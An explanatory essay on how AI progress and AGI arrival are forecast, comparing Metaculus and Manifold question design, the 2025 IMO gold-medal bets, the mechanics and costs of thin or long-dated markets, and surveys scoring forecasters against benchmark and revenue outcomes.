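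Many people complain that neither question captures what they mean by AGI. An AI could pass every test in both and still be unable to do most office jobs, because none of the tests involves weeks of work on one project. The harder question can also be too strict, since an AI that automated all office work but couldn't control a robot would never satisfy it. On Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader dismissed the Metaculus version as useless, and another preferred to ask whether an AI could take over a remote worker's job. Manifold also has a small market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, whose author worried that a rigid model unable to develop new abilities might qualify. It resolves on whether its author feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. It stood at 76%, but on so little trading that the price means almost nothing.

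Without agreed tests, people can announce AGI whenever they like. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society noted that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The Metaculus questions are clumsy, but they have criteria by which a forecast can be judged wrong.

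### One Olympiad, several answers

The 2025 IMO makes a clearer comparison, because everyone agrees on the main facts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades public predictions, counts the gold medal as a correct prediction. Traders who predicted the medal could still lose, depending on which market they chose.

The Manifold market tied to the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet resolved YES. Another market on the same contest required a publicly accessible model and resolved NO, because the models that won gold were experimental. Whoever wrote that rule may have had the sensible aim of excluding unverifiable claims from companies. But anyone who used the market to learn how good AI was at mathematics would have got the wrong answer. Polymarket, where people trade with real money, relied on two prize bodies to decide the outcome, so its traders had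 to predict both what AI could do and what those bodies would recognize.

Relying on an institution can also leave a question without an answer. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) was posted in September 2021, two years after the prize's last contest. It eventually resolved as ambiguous, so nobody got a score.

The market tied to the bet avoided these problems because traders could consult Christiano and Yudkowsky. In the dispute over the 2024 problems, one trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* thought that solving them should count if the model hadn't seen the questions, and pointed out that a Metaculus question about the 2025 informatics olympiad worked that way. YES was trading at about 82% at the time. Traders accepted that the decision belonged to the two men, and one said it would be fine as long as either of them made an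 unambiguous statement.

Christiano excluded the 2024 problems, but he was a party to the bet, and the exclusion favored his side. He was open about his reasons, and the medals in July made the issue moot. If every company had fallen one problem short in 2025 and then solved the 2024 paper in August, traders who had bought YES at 82% would have lost because of a ruling by someone who stood to gain from it. Manifold's users trusted him, probably with good reason, but trust would not have been enough with a less scrupulous judge or real money at stake.

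The easiest questions to settle tend to be about what people say. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, and the answer was no. Nobody could dispute that answer, but it reflects OpenAI's publicity more than GPT-5's abilities. Precise rules like this one avoid later arguments by moving the question away from what people wanted to know. A judge can keep to the original meaning, but then traders must also predict how the judge will interpret it.

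### What operationalizing loses, and some repairs

Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, came to doubt that good wording could solve the problem. When he left the company in April 2024, he wrote in *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* that operationalizing a question well is tricky and laborious, and "boils off much of the interesting nuance". He also thought that yes-or-no markets carry too few bits of information to guide decisions. Even Manifold's own team had failed to use its markets this way.

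The arithmetic supports his view. A yes-or-no answer conveys one bit only if both outcomes looked equally likely beforehand. If a market stands at 90% and resolves YES, its traders learn log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. Answers to questions about dates and quantities can convey more, but they lose nuance in the same way, as the four tests for weakly general AI show. Chen framed his farewell as a market that would resolve two years later based on whether he felt he regretted leaving. He didn't try to define regret with a measurable rule, and it is hard to think of one that would have worked better.

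Splitting a claim into several questions preserves more of its meaning. For the claim that AI will put people out of work, Metaculus asked whether employment in US finance and professional services would fall by more than 1% in any single month before 2030. In June 2026 the forecast probability was 6%. Those industries could lose 0.9% of their jobs every month for a year, about 10% in total, and the question would still resolve NO. A companion question about yearly losses would cover that case. In Metaculus's series about the world five years after AGI, the median forecast for the share of Americans in work was about 40%. That question is much closer to what people argue about than one about an Atari score, but only 28 people had answered it, and every question in the series depends on somebody first deciding that AGI has arrived.

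Other question writers let named judges decide the outcome. *Long list of AI questions*, a catalogue of possible forecasting questions, words many of them so that a "resolution council" would rule on the answer. This makes more questions usable, if someone can find a council willing to do the work. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* tried a vaguer version of the idea, and it went badly. The market linked to the Metaculus question but added that "industry experts" had to agree. One trader bet on NO because of Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system rule, as if the Metaculus text would decide. Another wanted to bet but refused, saying that industry experts are biased. The price at that point, 29%, was an average over people who were answering different questions. The panel for the Marcus–Brundage bet is better designed, since both sides must accept its members.

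The most careful way to fix a question is to write a new definition. In July 2022, a forecaster who considered the existing questions out of date wrote *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* on Metaculus. It drops the exams, the video game and the robot. Judges question the AI for at least two hours, and both they and the human participants must have expert knowledge of how current AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants, which means one person if there are five.

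That margin deals with the luck in the Loebner rules. Suppose an AI imitates people so well that four judges can't tell it from five humans, and each judge picks one of the six at random as the impostor. Each judge has a 1/6 chance of picking the AI, so at least two of the four pick a human about 98% of the time, compared with the 69% chance of a silver medal under the Loebner rules. The definition still requires someone to recruit a roomful of experts for hours of conversation. In October 2025 the question's median forecast was May 2029, a year and a half later than the date for weakly general AI and four years earlier than the date for general AI. It had 175 forecasters, about a tenth as many as the question with the Atari game.

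## Thin trading, locked-up stakes and the accuracy of AI forecasts

### Busy markets and idle ones

Some AI questions on Manifold attract very few traders. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on general AI had 23 in April 2026, while about 1,800 people had made forecasts on the original. The market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was much busier. By July 2025, about 2,900 people had traded a total of Ṁ5 million in it, compared with Ṁ12,000 in the general AI copy.

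| | Manifold's copy (mean date) | Metaculus original (median date) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | January 2036, 23 traders | April 2030, 1,499 forecasters |
| Spring 2026 | May 2036, 23 traders | September 2032, about 1,800 forecasters |

Manifold's traders and Metaculus users may agree about when general AI will arrive, even though Manifold displays a date several years later, because the two sites use different averages. Manifold shows the mean of its traders' distribution, and a long tail of late dates makes a mean later. In February 2025 the quartiles of the Metaculus forecast fell in 2026, 2030 and 2038. If the four quarters of that distribution averaged 2026, 2028.5, 2034 and 2056, its mean would be 2036.1, almost exactly Manifold's figure.

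Over the following year, the Metaculus median shifted later by almost two and a half years, according to a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. Manifold's date moved by four months, and its market had the same number of traders and about the same volume as a year before. The price barely moved mainly because almost nobody was trading. By early December 2026, the Metaculus median had moved back to April 2030.

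In a thin market, one person can set the price. A common type of market maker holds YES and NO shares, keeps the product of the two numbers constant, and sets the price of YES to the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares. Suppose a pool started with 1,000 of each, and trading has moved the price to 81%, leaving 484 YES shares and 2,065 NO. If someone spends Ṁ5,000 on YES, the pool gains 5,000 NO shares and gives up YES shares until only 142 remain, which raises the price to 98%. In early 2025, a trader spent the same amount in the IMO market and moved the price from 81% to 82%.

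*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that Metaculus users can't buy extra influence in this way. The post also found no sign that Manifold did better on questions with more forecasts, so a large number of forecasts doesn't guarantee accuracy.

The price in the busy IMO market also swung widely. One trader pushed it from 58% to 40% soon after the market opened in 2022. It was above 80% in early 2025, then fell to 45% by 12 July, just before the contest. A smaller market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, stood at 52% with 216 traders. One of them had pointed out that leading language models scored under 5% on the US olympiad that spring, although others replied that a newer model had scored about 25%. When OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the price in the larger market jumped to 93%.

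Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) says gold was unlikely according to prediction markets, which is a little strong for a price of 45%. It also quotes median forecasts for the year of the first AI gold medal. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. The forecasts improved greatly, but all three were later than the actual year, 2025.

Real money didn't make the answer clearer. Polymarket's version, whose outcome depended on two prize bodies, had 929 traders and $1 million of volume, according to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. At the end, months after the gold-level results, people were selling YES shares for a tenth of a cent.

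### The cost of waiting

The trader who pushed the IMO price down to 40% in 2022 called it a steal but complained in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that the trade would lock up the money for years. Someone replying on Manifold's behalf conceded that it isn't worth tying up mana in a long market when shorter ones are available.

Suppose a trader gives an event a 30% chance, the market resolves in four years, and she can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A guaranteed Ṁ1 in four years is worth Ṁ1/1.05⁴, or about Ṁ0.82, to her today. She will pay at most 0.3 × 0.82 = Ṁ0.25 for a YES share and 0.7 × 0.82 = Ṁ0.58 for a NO share. A NO share costs Ṁ0.58 when the YES price is 42%, so she has no reason to trade while the YES price is between 25% and 42%. If the market resolves in ten years, that range is 18% to 57%. The price in a long-running market can therefore be far from its best-informed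 traders' estimates without any of them finding it worthwhile to correct it.

Personal bets largely avoid this cost, because the parties usually don't have to put up money until the end. Helm-Burger could keep his $1,500 invested until 2030. But the loser may be unable or unwilling to pay so many years later. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to split a long bet into a series of two-year contracts, which limits how much either side can owe before settling.

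Manifold addresses this by lending people mana, which it can do freely because it issues the currency. According to a 2024 LessWrong review, *Manifold Markets*, these loans and a daily handout kept the reviewer from running out of mana while waiting for markets to resolve. One trader in the IMO market said in early 2025 that, with loans, a late resolution would cost little. In the example above, a free loan of the whole stake would remove the 5% cost of waiting, and the trader would buy YES at any price below 30%.

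But loans also let people bet more than they can repay. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a Manifold user who noticed that prices rarely get close to 100%, even when the outcome is certain. He borrowed heavily from other users and from the site, then lost the mana betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives. He tried to clear his debts by getting the Canadian market resolved wrongly and repaying people before anyone could correct the resolution. The transfers were soon undone, and he ended up Ṁ5 million in debt.

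Manifold also ran sweepstakes, in which users could win real money, but closed them in early 2025 and went back to play money alone. It told investors in a letter that few people had used the sweepstakes, that they had made the site confusing, and that looser regulation now favored established real-money rivals such as Kalshi. It planned to earn money from companies instead, through recruitment and sponsored tournaments.

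Play money has probably made Manifold less accurate. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* cites a comparison by the site Brier.fyi in which Manifold did worse than other platforms on questions they shared. But its prices were still well calibrated, and it covers many questions that other platforms don't. For most disputes about AI, there is no busy real-money market to use instead.

Former Manifold executives have tried to fill part of that gap. *Manifold spin off MNX* (February 2026) announced a separate real-money exchange for trading on AI benchmark scores, the price of computing power and company valuations. In October, MNX added futures on the valuations of private AI companies, which expire at the end of 2027. According to BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026), the exchange had raised $6.4 million but did not yet serve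 US customers. If no public valuation is available, MNX can set the final price itself, so its traders also depend on the judge's decision.

Manifold itself still uses mana, its play money. Its market *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* lets people bet on the MNX price, and had 104 traders in November 2026. Traders can leave at the current price at any time, but while they hold their bets, one side pays the other an hourly fee. People betting on a fall were paying 0.022% an hour, or about half a percent a day, so holding a bet was expensive here too.

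These exchanges do little to hold people accountable for what they say. A commenter on the MNX announcement argued that anonymous trading hides what insiders believe, and leaned towards recommending bets between named people instead. A company's valuation is also a poor proxy for most of the disputed questions; for example, Anthropic could be worth trillions of dollars whether or not its systems are safe.

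### Collecting on the end of the world

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if she is right. AI Impacts suggests this may also distort markets on AI timelines, because many people think human-level AI could cause extinction.

In 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky arranged a bet on AI catastrophe so that Yudkowsky, who expects one, would get money while he could still use it. Caplan paid him $100 at the start. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI beyond human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

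The arrangement is effectively a loan, so an observer can't work out Yudkowsky's probability of disaster from the odds without knowing his discount rate. Doubling in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If Yudkowsky valued future money as much as present money, he would gain on average only if he put the chance of disaster above 50%. If he discounted future money by 3% a year, the threshold would fall to 27%, and at 5.5% he would break even with no chance of disaster.

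Caplan also has to trust that Yudkowsky will be able to pay in 2030. If Yudkowsky keeps the $100 in the bank so that he can pay, he gets no benefit from having it early. And only Yudkowsky risks public embarrassment, because if he won, nobody would be alive to give him credit.

Scoring rules have the same flaw. A forecaster who cared only about points should put the chance of extinction at zero, whatever she believes, because she will be scored only if people survive. Metaculus users put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. The 168 forecasters may believe that, but they could not improve their scores by giving a higher number.

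### Forecasts against results

Public bets on AI have settled only a handful of questions. Researchers can survey hundreds of people on the same questions and compare their answers with what happened. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran such a survey, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had heard about it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. They were a fairly junior group, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

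| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 55% (72% after OpenAI's o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
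| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Its persuasion risk level rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | Void |
| Its model autonomy risk level rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
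| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were very close to the actual results. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing scores that would make their models look dangerous.

The risk forecasts are less useful than they look. Two of the three that could be scored were on the right side of 50%, but on Metaculus' baseline score the three would earn 26, −74 and 38 points, slightly worse in total than answering 50% every time. Many respondents wrongly doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. All four questions depended on what one company decided about its own products.

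The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure for revenue. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected it to double or triple. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, still far below the actual result. The respondents underestimated AI sales by nearly half, even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone.

Most other groups did worse. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitics, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

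Some of Todd's figures come from LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict long-term risks. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest group had made its almost perfect forecast for the end of 2025 months before Todd made his. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

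The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, 28 years early, although formal validation could take several years. A computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

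Todd chose these comparisons after the fact, and they are far from independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and anyone who expected it to slow down again would have been wrong on nearly every benchmark. So the groups' ranking may depend more on whether they expected a slowdown than on how well they judged each benchmark. The same groups mostly agreed, correctly, that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now.

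### Whether scores can settle the larger dispute

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people with longer timelines, but the two groups scored about the same. The small advantage of those with longer timelines wasn't statistically significant, so short-range accuracy didn't show which group was right about AGI. One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how far benchmark scores translate into the ability to do real work.

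An earlier tournament had a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and later scored the questions that had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so skilled forecasters had few chances to stand out. LEAP should be a better test, because the same people repeatedly answer questions about a fast-moving subject, which can show who corrects their mistakes first.

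The institute tested the idea of a crux more directly in a 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 22 participants, half worried about AI and half skeptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much toward the other during the study, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

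Bayes' rule helps explain why. To raise their estimate from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. That is about 7.7 bits of evidence, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet was worth at most one. A single benchmark result or product launch by 2030 is very unlikely to provide that much evidence, though a long series of surprises might.

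The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do such harm, and forecasts of the speed of AI progress are relevant to that.
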